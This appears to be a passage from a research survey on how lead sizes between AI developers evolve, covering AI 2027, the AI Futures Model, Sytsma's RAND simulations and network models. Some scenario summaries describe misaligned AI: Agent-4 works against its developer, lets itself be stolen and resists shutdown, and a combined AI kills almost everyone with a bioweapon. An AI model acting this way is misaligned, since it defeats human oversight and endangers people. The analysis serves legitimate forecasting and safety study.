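In both endings, the United States and China agree to build chips that can run only an AI combining the goals of the American and Chinese systems. In the racing ending, both systems are misaligned, and the combined AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the slowdown ending, only the Chinese system is misaligned.

This is a surprisingly good result for a follower. In the takeoff forecast, the last step to superintelligence takes the leader about two months, so a rival two months behind at the end would trail by the equivalent of about 95 years of human-only research. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a lead equivalent to 30 years of ordinary progress could be enough to defeat the rest of the world, but he meant a lead in technology in general, including weapons that countries had already built. OpenBrain's lead is in AI software, and turning it into military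 power takes factories. In both countries, AI-run robots spend 2028 and 2029 building those factories in special economic zones, so the follower has some time to respond.

Lifland suggested ways a short lead could grow. He told AXRP that two months is a very wide gap during a fast takeoff. Chips would be worth much more to the company with the better AI, so it might be able to buy them from its rivals. It could also use its AI to lobby for the government's support. The lead would then affect the compute shares that helped produce it, which the supplements do not model.

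### titotal's objections to the forecasts

In June 2025, the blogger titotal published a long critique of AI 2027's forecasting. It mainly criticized the timelines model, which predicts when the superhuman coder will arrive, so it affects the takeoff and the lead only indirectly.

One objection was to the model's curve for AI's time horizon. In one version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings would take only ten times as long as the first, so the time horizon becomes infinite on a date that doesn't depend on today's time horizon. Lifland told AXRP that he originally chose the 10% because it seemed roughly reasonable. titotal also pointed out that a published graph did not show the model's own output. The AI Futures Project later replaced the graph and acknowledged a mistake in how it had drawn the curve.

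Lifland accepted some of titotal's specific criticisms and changed the model, but he rejected the argument that this kind of forecasting has little value. The team had already begun revising the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* in May 2025 after earlier feedback. A July update pushed the median date a year and a half later, and the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then pushed full automation of coding about three to five years later.

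The timelines model's dates were also too early because it ignored diminishing returns, but Lifland told AXRP that the takeoff forecast avoids this error. The forecast compares people and AI working on the same step, and its estimate of how long people would take already allows for problems getting harder. This reasoning is correct for the method, but it means the allowance for diminishing returns depends entirely on the human-only times, which he considers the weakest part of the forecast.

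The takeoff forecast assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, so a later arrival would not change the forecast length of takeoff. But Lifland thinks the arrival date and the length of takeoff are closely linked, so evidence for a later arrival also suggests a slower takeoff. If AI needs more compute and better algorithms than expected to automate coding, it will probably also need more than expected to get from there to superintelligence.

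A slower takeoff would put DeepCent in a much better position. The AI Futures Project thinks the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times more slowly. If the first step took five times as long, a follower two months behind would have a research speed-up of about 19, rather than 9, when the leader reached 25.

A later takeoff could also reduce the compute gap. The AI Futures Project argues that China cannot make enough advanced chips to matter by 2027, partly because its biggest chip company, Huawei, depends on advanced wafers from Taiwan. That argument is weaker for a takeoff in the 2030s, because Chinese manufacturers would have had several more years to catch up.

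## How do the AI Futures Project's later models and scenarios treat rivals?

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project merged AI 2027's timelines and takeoff forecasts into a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. Like the earlier Full Takeoff Model, which it builds on, it measures capability by effective compute, but it simulates only the leading company rather than a whole economy. Rivals appear in separate scenarios, whose writers decide how far behind the rivals start.

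### Three stages and one company

The first stage predicts when the Automated Coder arrives. The AI Futures Project started from METR's time horizon trend and guessed what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. The simulation then adjusts the date for slower growth in chips and staff, for the help AI gives along the way, and for the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last.

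The second stage is about research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. The central equation is

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput depends on coding labour and on compute for experiments, and neither can fully replace the other. It rises with compute to the power 0.65 when compute is scarce, and with the square root of coding labour when labour is scarce. The median human researcher at the company has a taste of 1 and the best has 3.7, so the best gets 3.7 times as much out of the same experiments. AI first replaces the researchers with the worst taste, so it makes little difference until its taste surpasses that of the good ones. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human's taste and makes all the company's researchers obsolete. AI 2027 used almost the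 same name for a stronger system, which also had to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous.

In the third stage, AI does all the research and keeps improving until it approaches the limits of intelligence. It first becomes Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, AI reaches this milestone when it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. Superintelligence comes later, when AI is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional. The AI Futures Project calculates these general milestones very roughly from the AI's research ability.

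The model's main inputs are the leading project's compute and human workforce over time. It includes no second project and no term for ideas that come from other companies or leak to them.

With Lifland's inputs, the median date for the Automated Coder was late 2030. Superintelligence followed within a year in 26% of runs and within three years in 43%. Lifland's own forecasts were higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo made similar adjustments. He didn't trust the model much on timelines, and he trusted it less on takeoff.

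### What the outputs depend on

The Automated Coder's arrival date is extremely sensitive to the shape of the time-horizon trend. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one input, which sets how much easier each doubling gets, can move the date from 2028 to 2049. It recommends directly measuring how much AI speeds up work, because time horizons are too poorly defined to settle that input's value.

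The length of takeoff depends more on how quickly research taste improves as effective compute grows. The AI Futures Project calls it a "taste-only singularity" when better taste alone, with no extra compute or coding, makes each doubling of the research speed-up faster than the last. This happens in 38% of runs. In the median run, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, whereas in AI 2027's takeoff forecast each took about 30% less time.

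At the median values, doubling software efficiency raises the AI's research taste by 19% but makes the next improvement 24% harder to find, so with fixed compute each doubling takes about 5% longer than the last. But the company's compute also grows. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), which presents a later variant of the model, gives a rate of about 180% a year. Growth at that rate more than doubles research effort every year. Leaving aside training time and the limits of intelligence, it would keep software progress accelerating until software efficiency was doubling about 17 to 20 times a year.

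This matters for a lead because rivals can buy chips too. Suppose a follower has worse software but gets the same number of chips as the leader on the same dates. In the median run, the ratio between their software efficiencies slowly shrinks, because each new improvement is harder for the leader to find. The gap in time between them shrinks faster, because both companies are speeding up. In runs with a taste-only singularity, the ratio grows instead.

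A follower with half the leader's chips does worse. Once AI does all the research, the follower's experiment throughput is 64% to 71% of the leader's, according to the equations. Even with the same software, it has only half as much effective compute for training, so its AI also has slightly worse research taste. Together these effects slow its software progress to 54% to 60% of the leader's pace, close to the 61% that AI 2027's supplement implied for DeepCent.

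Taste can also make up for a lot of compute. If the leader's AI has the taste of the best human researcher and the follower's has that of the median one, the follower would need roughly 7 to 14 times as many chips to do as much research. A large compute share may therefore protect a trailing company less than it seems to, at least if the guesses about taste used in the model are right. Those guesses are based on small surveys and on how quickly AI passed through the human range at other tasks.

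In the simulations, early takeoffs also tend to be fast. Among runs that produce a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a stronger feedback loop than the median in AI 2027's takeoff forecast, compared with 17% of all runs. The same lead in time would then give a larger lead in capability if takeoff came early. Kokotajlo was not sure about the pattern, because the company would have far more compute available in a late takeoff.

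### The 2026 updates

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. That summer, the team began predicting the milestone mainly from coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers. It also began to simulate the leader's training runs, because its earlier model ignored the time needed to retrain a model with new algorithms. Including that time made very fast takeoffs less likely, as Ord's argument about generation times would suggest.

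A much bigger change came in November. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was making progress at 1.9 times its historical rate, and METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate (roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Less than three months earlier, the chance of a pace that high by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

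The result was awkward because in December the team had changed its model to assume that AI would help research less before it could do all the coding. That change accounted for about two years of the delay in the new model's forecast for the superhuman coder. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that when the team reproduced AI 2027's trajectory in the newer model, the trajectory reached the 1.7-fold pace only around April 2027. On this measure, actual progress was about five months ahead of the scenario.

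Lifland and colleagues then forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold pace in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the gain in research speed per point of general AI ability | July or December 2027 |
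| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

All of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Most of these methods extend a trend and give little information about the speed of takeoff after the milestone. The filtered model gives more, but its filter favours a fast takeoff because it keeps only runs in which AI already helps research a great deal, and in those runs AI tends to keep helping a great deal later. When the team also required the pace in May 2026 to be only 1.2 times the historical one, the forecasts moved later. So the update is good evidence that takeoff could start soon, but weaker evidence about how fast it would go.

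At 1.7 times the historical pace, a six-month lead amounts to about ten months of ordinary progress. But METR's estimate was for one company, and neither the filtered model nor the simple extrapolations simulate its competitors. Lifland and colleagues discuss a rival mainly in connection with theft. They think that if a company trains a superhuman researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe and might get the weights too. This implies that the follower could be much closer to the leader than its own research alone would bring it.

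### Would the acceleration keep a leader ahead?

Tadepalli (2026), who objects to the November forecast in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's speed. METR said that faster growth in training compute was not a large part of the explanation, but it did not rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Doubling the usual growth rate of experiment compute could by itself raise overall progress by about 24%.

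Tadepalli also finds the staff estimates hard to believe. In informal polls at Anthropic, reported speed-ups reached 12-fold in October 2026. He considers a more modest figure of 7-fold. If the pace of work rises only with the square root of headcount, making everyone 7 times as fast is equivalent to having 49 times as many people. Anthropic should then prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount to use its frontier AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2. That implies a speed-up of about 1.3. This probably understates the total effect of AI, since the comparison is with an older model rather than no AI, but 1.3 is still far below 7.

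If Tadepalli is right, chips explain more of the lead than the AI Futures Model implies, and AI researchers less, so a follower with enough money could recover more easily. He sees Google DeepMind as an example. Many people, including him, had stopped considering it a frontier developer because they assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic's better internal models would keep them ahead. Its Gemini 4 models then closed most of the public gap in autumn 2026, although its results on automating research looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic.

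Tadepalli accepts that DeepMind's internal models are probably still behind. The comeback is therefore evidence against an early lock-in, in which a company's AI advantage compounds until nobody can catch up, but it is weak evidence about what would happen at higher levels of automation. In the AI Futures Model, this compounding is weak while AI only assists researchers and strongest after AI has replaced them.

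People also disagree about the step from a superhuman researcher to TED-AI. Many who expect longer timelines think AI would need data from fields outside AI research, which automating AI research doesn't provide. ronbodkin builds a version of this concern into the model by splitting research taste into two skills. The first, judging which small experiments will still work at scale, is fairly easy to check. The second, judging whether a better score reflects anything of real value, is much harder to check and so harder to train.

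In the AI Futures Model, taste improves by 3 standard deviations of human ability for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. TED-AI arrives in June 2027 if both parts of taste improve at that rate, but in February 2029 if the second part improves by only 0.5 standard deviations. The slower value is a guess, but a 20-month delay would give a company six months behind time to copy methods, raise money and install new chips before the leader had AI that could dominate the wider economy.

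### Two rivals one month behind

By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo no longer expected any company to have as large a lead as OpenBrain has in AI 2027. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a closer race. Two fictional American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, start 2027 one month behind OpenBrain, while DeepCent is more than six months behind.

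Numbers from AI 2027's takeoff forecast suggest that developers only a month apart can become quite unequal. When the leader's research speed-up reaches 25, a rival on the same path one month behind has a speed-up of about 14, and a rival two months behind has about 9. A one-month lead at that point amounts to roughly 18 months of human-only research.

OpenBrain's lead grows over the summer. Elaris has more compute, but it keeps its AI's reasoning in readable text so that people can check it, while OpenBrain switches to a faster form that people can't read. NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute that goes to safety from 4% to 9% after its AI causes four deaths in a hospital. The extra safety work can't explain much of the growing gap. If the compute came evenly from everything else, the AI Futures Model's equations imply that research would slow by about 3%, or two days over two months.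 Refusing an efficient method, as Elaris does, could slow research far more.

China then overtakes the United States through theft and an American shutdown, rather than through better research. Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2 early in the year. In October they steal Agent-4, OpenBrain's first superhuman AI researcher, which is working against OpenBrain and deliberately lets the theft succeed. DeepCent uses Agent-4 to make its own AI nearly as capable. Meanwhile, the American government concludes that Agent-4 is probably misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut it down, which leaves China with the best AI still running by early November.

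The close American rival is useful for safety because a second developer near the frontier makes the leader easier to stop, though it also pressures the leader to hurry. The government uses Elaris's AI to help test Agent-4, and after the shutdown it makes OpenBrain sell most of its compute to Elaris, which has merged with NeuroMorph. In AI 2027, by contrast, stopping Agent-4 means going back to one of OpenBrain's older models.

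The writers changed two of AI 2027's assumptions, the size of the American gap and how hard Agent-4 resists being shut down, and extrapolated what they thought would follow, without simulating several companies. They kept AI 2027's timeline so that fewer things would differ. But alignment is also slightly easier, the government more competent and AI more persuasive, so the different outcome can't be attributed to the smaller gap alone. The writers also chose to include the theft and the shutdown, which cause the largest change in the order of the race.

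### A slower takeoff and more chips

In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, which country leads depends on how long takeoff lasts. The United States leads in the fast branch, while China takes a narrow lead in the slow branch because it produces more chips.

The AI Futures Model could not have produced this, because it takes the leader's compute as given and does not include chip factories or a second country, so the writer had to supply the Chinese path separately. The idea is still plausible, and it resembles the argument by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill that China could benefit once progress depends on building factories.

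A simple example shows how the length of takeoff could reverse a lead. Suppose China starts with half as much AI compute as the United States and doubles its stock every year, while the American stock doubles every 18 months:

| Years into takeoff | China's compute relative to America's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 100% |
| 6 | 200% |

The United States still has much more compute at the end of a one-year takeoff, but in a six-year takeoff China has more for the last three years. The growth rates are invented and might not last. The leader's AI could help its country design better chips or build factories sooner, so the American growth rate might rise too.

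In December 2025, Lifland gave a 40% chance that getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence would take more than three years. The November update made an early takeoff look more likely. This favours the fast branch, because China would have had less time to expand its chip industry and because early takeoffs tend to be faster in the model.

### A hidden project with a four-hundredth of the world's chips

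*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2026, has a much larger gap. It describes an international agreement on AI development and considers a hidden project that breaks it. The hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with some 200 million worldwide.

That is 0.25% of the world's compute and, by Dean's figures, about as many chips as OpenAI had around the start of 2025. The hidden project might also have much better algorithms than OpenAI had then.

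How fast it could move depends on what else it has. Take as a comparison an unrestricted leader with 20% of the world's chips, the share that OpenBrain has in August 2027. The leader then has 80 times the hidden project's compute. The AI Futures Model's equations, with its median values and AI doing all the research, give these rough results:

| What the hidden project has | Speed relative to the leader | Time to match one year of the leader's progress |
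|---|---|---|
| The leader's model weights | 6% to 11% | 9 to 17 years |
| The leader's algorithms, but a model it trained itself | 2% to 4% | 26 to 51 years |

The lower figure in each speed range applies if compute for experiments is the bottleneck, and the higher one applies if AI labour is. Stolen weights are worth about three times as much as leaked algorithms, because they come with the benefits of a training run 80 times the size. The project would still have to run the model on its own few chips.

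These figures suggest that a hidden project would fall far behind an unrestricted leader, but under an agreement it would be competing with declared developers that had slowed down. If they were moving at a twentieth of that leader's speed, a hidden project with stolen weights could keep up with them or gain on them. The danger therefore depends on how much the agreement slows the declared developers, as well as on how many chips it misses.

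Leaked algorithms can partly make up for missing compute. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently improved roughly threefold a year. At that pace, nearly four years of progress would offset an 80-fold shortage of chips. A hidden project that received every new idea could then train roughly what the leader could train four years earlier. Stopping leaks to a project this size might matter more than slowing the project's own research.

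A hidden project may not be able to rely on leaks, because some algorithms work best at large scale. If a leaked algorithm followed the same pattern as the change from LSTMs to transformers, it would be worth less than half as much to a developer with an 80th of the leader's compute. The hidden project would also have few chips to spare for adapting other people's methods to its own hardware. An agreement that slowed declared research would also reduce the supply of new algorithms, though the project could still use those that had already leaked.

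The AI Futures Model can help estimate how fast a hidden project would move, since a user can set the project's compute lower. It cannot predict how many chips an agreement would fail to find, or which ideas would leak. The figure of 500,000 undetected chips therefore has to rest on a judgement about inspection and secrecy, and the project's progress depends heavily on that number. With ten times as many chips and the same stolen model, the project would move about three to four and a half times as fast.

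## What do simulations built for two competitors find?

In the AI Futures Project's scenarios, the writers choose how far behind a rival starts and how fast it moves. A few other models instead calculate the rival's progress, or the gap itself. The most developed of these is Sytsma's RAND model of two economic blocs that both use AGI. In about half of its 4,000 simulated races, the leader's income reaches at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

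### Gaps that feed one another

Each gap between the blocs is the logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. The model always tracks three of them:

- Technology quality, Δx, is how much a unit of labour can produce, whether human or AI.
- Deployment, Δz, is how much AI adds to each bloc's workforce.
- Hardware, Δh, is the capacity to run AI, including chips, data centres and power.

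In slightly simplified notation, they change as follows:

rate of change of Δx = φ + λ₁Δx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

rate of change of Δz = ξ + ρΔx + λ₂Δz − τ × (the amount by which Δz exceeds Δh)

rate of change of Δh = ψ + μΔy + λ₃Δh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start. They widen the gaps for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fade. Each λ is the effect of a gap on its own growth, which can be negative if, for example, the follower copies the leader.

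The other parameters link the gaps to one another. Wider use of AI teaches a bloc how to improve it (β), and better AI is easier to put to use (ρ). A bloc cannot run more AI than its hardware supports, so τ reduces deployment that exceeds this limit. A richer bloc can buy more hardware (μ).

The income gap, Δy, depends on technology, deployment and a fourth gap, Δκ, in ordinary capital such as machinery and buildings:

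Δy = 0.3Δκ + 0.7(Δx + Δz)

If capital adjusts quickly, investment follows productivity immediately and Δy equals Δx + Δz. If capital adjusts slowly, Δκ takes several years to catch up. When hardware is short, Δh replaces Δz in both versions, because a bloc gets no output from AI it cannot run.

### When a lead keeps growing

Once the head start has faded, the parameters alone determine whether the gaps close. The table gives the main condition for closing in each of the four cases.

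| | Hardware is plentiful | Hardware is short |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts fast | λ₁λ₂ > βρ | λ₁(λ₃ + μ) > βμ |
| Capital adjusts slowly | Same condition, but income gaps develop later | A longer condition that also includes delays in capital |

In the top row, λ₁ + λ₂ or λ₁ + λ₃ + μ must also be negative. The left-hand side of each inequality is the strength of the forces that close gaps, and the right-hand side is the strength of a loop that widens them. When hardware is plentiful, better AI leads to wider use, which leads to better AI, a loop Sytsma calls the development flywheel. When hardware is scarce, the loop depends on money instead, because the leader earns more, buys more hardware, runs more AI and learns from it.

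These conditions are why Sytsma considers an intelligence explosion (here, a positive λ₁) sufficient but not necessary for lasting dominance. Since λ₂ is always negative in the simulations and λ₃ + μ is never positive, a positive λ₁ makes the left-hand side zero or less, and the gap widens. But a strong enough loop can also widen the gap when λ₁ is negative.

One of Sytsma's example parameter sets shows this. All three λs are −0.2, so each gap would shrink by about a fifth a year on its own. The links are strong, with β and ρ at 0.9 and μ at 0.1. The comparison is 0.04 against 0.81 with plentiful hardware and 0.02 against 0.09 with scarce hardware, so the lead grows in both cases.

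Suppose a six-month head start gives the leader a 28% advantage in each of the three areas, and capital adjusts fast. Deployment gets ahead of hardware almost at once, so the equations for scarce hardware apply:

| Years after the head start | Technology ratio | Hardware ratio | Income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 2.4 | 22 |
| 12.6 | 27 | 3.7 | 100 |

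The logarithm of the income ratio eventually grows by about 15% a year, so the ratio grows doubly exponentially. By year 20 the leader would be about 1.8 million times as rich as its competitor.

In another example, the "stable gap", each λ is −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With scarce hardware, the comparison is 0.015 against 0.01, so the gap closes, but very slowly. From the same start, the leader is still 43% richer after 20 years. With plentiful hardware, the comparison is 0.0225 against 0.08, so the leader pulls away.

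### What the 4,000 runs show

Sytsma ran 500 simulations for each combination of the four head-start lengths and the two speeds of capital adjustment. Each run drew its parameters independently, with every value in a range equally likely:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Technology gap's effect on itself (λ₁) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| Deployment gap's effect on itself (λ₂) | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| Hardware gap's effect on itself (λ₃) | −0.37 to −0.10 |
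| Learning from deployment (β) | 0 to 1 |
| Effect of technology on deployment (ρ) | 0 to 1 |
| Effect of income on hardware (μ) | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| Strength of the hardware limit (τ) | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Output of an AI worker relative to a human | 1 to 16 times |
| Each part of the head start (φ, ξ, ψ) | 0 to 1 |

Some of these ranges are loosely based on evidence. The range for λ₂ comes from how quickly people adopted smartphones, and the one for λ₃ from how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres. The range for μ runs from roughly today's spending on cloud infrastructure to wartime mobilisation. There is no evidence for β and ρ, so Sytsma lets their effects range from none to dominant.

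The report labels a run "DEA-100" if the lead keeps growing and the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's by year 20. If the blocs started with equal incomes, the leader's annual growth rate would have to be about 26 percentage points higher throughout to reach that ratio. Lowering the threshold to 50 adds only about one percentage point to the share of runs that reach it. The table averages the results for fast and slow capital.

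| Length of head start | Gap closes | Gap grows but stays below 100-fold | DEA-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

A longer head start leads to a larger gap by year 20 but does not make the gap more likely to grow, because in the equations the size of a lead has no effect on whether it closes. Slow capital delays divergence and lowers the DEA-100 share from 54% to 47%.

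Of the 2,024 DEA-100 runs, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. The main driver was the reinvestment of income in hardware in another 80 runs and the development flywheel in the remaining two. The flywheel is rarely the sole cause because growing deployment usually leads to a hardware shortage, and reinvestment then takes over. Runs with an explosion took about ten years on average to reach the threshold, and the others generally took longer.

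The overall share of runs that reached DEA-100, 51%, depends heavily on the range for λ₁. Five eighths of that range is positive, so about 2,500 of the runs contained an explosion by construction. About 78% of those runs reached DEA-100, compared with about 5% of the rest. If only a fifth of the runs had contained an explosion, the overall share would have been about 20%.

Lasting dominance without an explosion is therefore possible in the model, but extreme dominance is uncommon. The lead kept growing in roughly 44% of the runs without an explosion, usually slowly. Across all runs where the gap grew but stayed below 100-fold, the leader was on average only 30% richer in year 20. A follower might reasonably think it still has time to solve that problem.

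Hardware shortages also explain most of the convergence. The gap closed in about 56% of the runs without an explosion. Going by the condition in the table of cases, it would have closed in only about 14% of them if hardware had always been plentiful.

The upper limit for λ₁ is also questionable. Sytsma bases it on work by Eth and Davidson, and assumes that automated research makes the leader's software progress four times as fast, that half of that progress counts towards technology quality, and that a quarter of the advantage remains after copying. The technology gap then grows by about 0.5 a year. But λ₁ multiplies the gap, so a λ₁ of 0.5 gives that growth only when the gap is 1, a 2.7-fold lead. When the leader's technology is 100 times better, the same λ₁ widens the gap 4.6 times as fast as the calculation supports.

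### What the follower can do about it

To test what a follower could do, Sytsma reran each DEA-100 run from the point where the leader first became five times as rich as the follower, using one of two policies.

"Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, supply chains and infrastructure. At medium strength it cuts β and μ by 20%, lowers λ₁ by 0.04 and λ₃ by 0.02, and tightens the hardware limit. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, purchasing rules and limits on platform access to keep the leader's AI out of other countries. It cuts ρ by 20% and β by 10%, and lowers λ₂ by 0.02. The weak versions halve these changes, and the strong versions increase them by half.

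| Policy | DEA-100 avoided, with an explosion | DEA-100 avoided, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 67% |
| Strong denial | 11% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

Policies that failed to prevent a 100-fold gap sometimes delayed it. Strong denial delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years in races with an explosion and 6.9 years in races without one. The 6.9-year average comes from only about 80 races.

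The policies do poorly against an explosion partly because they are small. Even strong denial lowers λ₁, which can be as high as 0.5, by only 0.06. That reduction is enough to end the explosion in about one in eight of the draws that contain one. A policy that slowed the leader's AI research more might do much better.

Sytsma also started the policies at other income gaps. With an explosion, strong denial prevents about a quarter of DEA-100s if it starts early, but its success rate drops quickly as the starting gap grows. Without an explosion, strong denial works about equally well across the earlier starting points, while delay reduces the success of the weak and medium versions more.

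Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The results with an explosion support this better than the others. In the worked example above, medium denial leaves the leader about 33 times as rich in year 20 if it starts at a fivefold gap, and about 180 times as rich if it starts at a 20-fold gap. But strong denial starting at the 20-fold gap holds the ratio to about 22, so the late, forceful policy limits the gap more than the early, moderate one.

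Either way, a trailing bloc with a fifth of the leader's income could restrict the leader's access to chips or equipment only if it or its allies controlled part of the supply chain.

### If people still matter

Sytsma assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly, so a bloc can keep adding AI workers without running short of people. An appendix relaxes this by combining the two kinds of labour with a CES formula. If a is the number of AI workers per person and η is the output of each relative to a human, then

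effective labour per person = (1 + (ηa)^ε)^(1/ε)

Setting ε = 1 gives the original model. Lower values make AI a worse substitute. Economists measure substitutability with the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ε). The table shows the percentage growth in effective labour when a bloc adds 1% more AI workers.

| AI labour relative to human labour (ηa) | Perfect substitutes | Elasticity of 2 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
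|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

When AI labour is scarce, imperfect substitution makes an extra AI worker more valuable, so it can either widen or narrow an income gap. Sytsma therefore finds no general rule for how it affects dominance. In the appendix, Sytsma argues that the original result holds again once AI does most of the work, and the column for an elasticity of 2 supports this.

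That argument holds only if the elasticity is above 1. At 0.5, a bloc that already has 100 times as much AI labour as human labour gains almost nothing from adding more, because the supply of human labour limits output. More deployment would then add little to the leader's income, and so to its spending on hardware. In the Full Takeoff Model, tasks that still need humans can similarly hold back the rest, with an elasticity of about 0.67. This may be less of a problem for an AGI that can do every job, but laws or customers might still require a human for some of them.

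Imperfect substitution would do less to stop an intelligence explosion, because the technology gap feeds on itself whatever happens to deployment.

### If the parameters change or the AI misbehaves

Assuming that parameters stay constant matters more for the explosion. A run with a λ₁ of 0.5 keeps that value for 20 years. In Davidson and Houlden's median run, returns fall below 1 within five months, and most of a follower's three-month disadvantage is gone after two years. If λ₁ stayed at 0.5 for only two years, a 28% technology lead would grow to about twofold, ignoring learning from deployment, and could then start to shrink.

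Catching up might also get easier as the gap widens, because there is more to copy. Sytsma notes that this could turn endless divergence into a very large but finite gap. However, Davidson and Kokotajlo's exchange about copying suggests that a follower with much weaker AI may be too slow to copy anything before it is obsolete. The linear equations are meant to approximate behavior around a reference point, so they are least reliable at the 100-fold gaps used in the headline result.

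The model also assumes that AGI does what its operators want. The assumption probably favours the leader, which deploys more AI and depends on it more. In the AI Futures Project's scenario about competing AIs, the American government shuts down the country's best system because it is misaligned, and China moves ahead. Sytsma's equations don't include such a shutdown, which would suddenly reduce the technology and deployment gaps. A loss of control that harmed both blocs would make the income ratio irrelevant.

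### Developers that learn from one another

Sytsma treats copying as shrinking the leader's advantage, but the leader may also learn from the follower. Burtsev's network model includes learning in both directions. Its nodes can be laboratories, companies or countries.

Each developer's own research loop has a number like the R in the single-developer equation, and its gains compound if that number is above 1. Similar numbers measure how much each developer gains from the others. Burtsev puts all these numbers in a matrix and calculates its spectral radius. If the spectral radius is above 1, gains compound across the network as a whole.

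For two identical developers, let s be the number for each one's own feedback loop and t the number for what each gets from the other. Their combined progress compounds if s + t is above 1, but the gap between them grows only if s − t is above 1.

| Own loop (s) | Transfer (t) | Combined progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Compounds (1.1) | Closes (0.5) |
| 1.2 | 0.1 | Compounds (1.3) | Grows (1.1) |
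| 1.2 | 0.3 | Compounds (1.5) | Closes (0.9) |

So takeoff does not have to widen a lead. In the last row, each developer could take off alone, but they share enough for the follower to catch up.

Sharing can erase a head start between equals, but it may not make up for a lasting disadvantage such as worse chips or fewer researchers. Suppose the leader's own loop is 0.9, the follower's is 0.7, and each gets 0.3 from the other. The network's number is about 1.12, so both accelerate, but the follower's gains settle at about 72% of the leader's and the gap keeps growing.

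Burtsev also simulates a race between blocs. The number for each bloc's own loop is below 1, but transfer between the leading blocs raises the network's number to about 1.15. The blocs put in 20% more effort than in the reference case, and improvements take a year to feed back. The first bloc reaches human-level AI after 9 years, slightly sooner than in the open group described earlier. It then takes another 4.4 years to reach superintelligence, compared with 2.8 in the open group. These numbers, too, are only illustrative.

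### A follower with its own path

Gan's simulation gives the leader and the follower separate paths and covers a much shorter period than Sytsma's. Capability runs from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end, compute doubles every six months for both developers, and copying closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month.

If both race at full speed, the follower never overtakes. Solving Gan's equations for both sides gives this path:

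| Month | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.06 | 6 months |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 5.9 months |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 5.7 months |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 4.8 months |

The capability gap between the leader and the follower grows about elevenfold, while the follower's calendar lag shrinks by more than a month. If the leader stopped at any point during the race, the follower would need at least 9.9 months to catch up.

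The leader can slow down a lot and stay ahead because the follower relies heavily on copying. At the same capability and date, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed, the speed that 1.7% of the leader's compute would give. The follower cannot overtake as long as the leader goes at least that fast. The leader could cut the share of its compute spent on research from 50% to just under 1% and still finish barely ahead. If it cut the share to 0.5%, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

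Relying on this margin would be risky because copying's share of the follower's progress depends on the assumed lag and catch-up time. In a simplified version of the model with a 12-month catch-up time, copying supplies 94% of that progress if the lag is four months, but 58% if it is eight.

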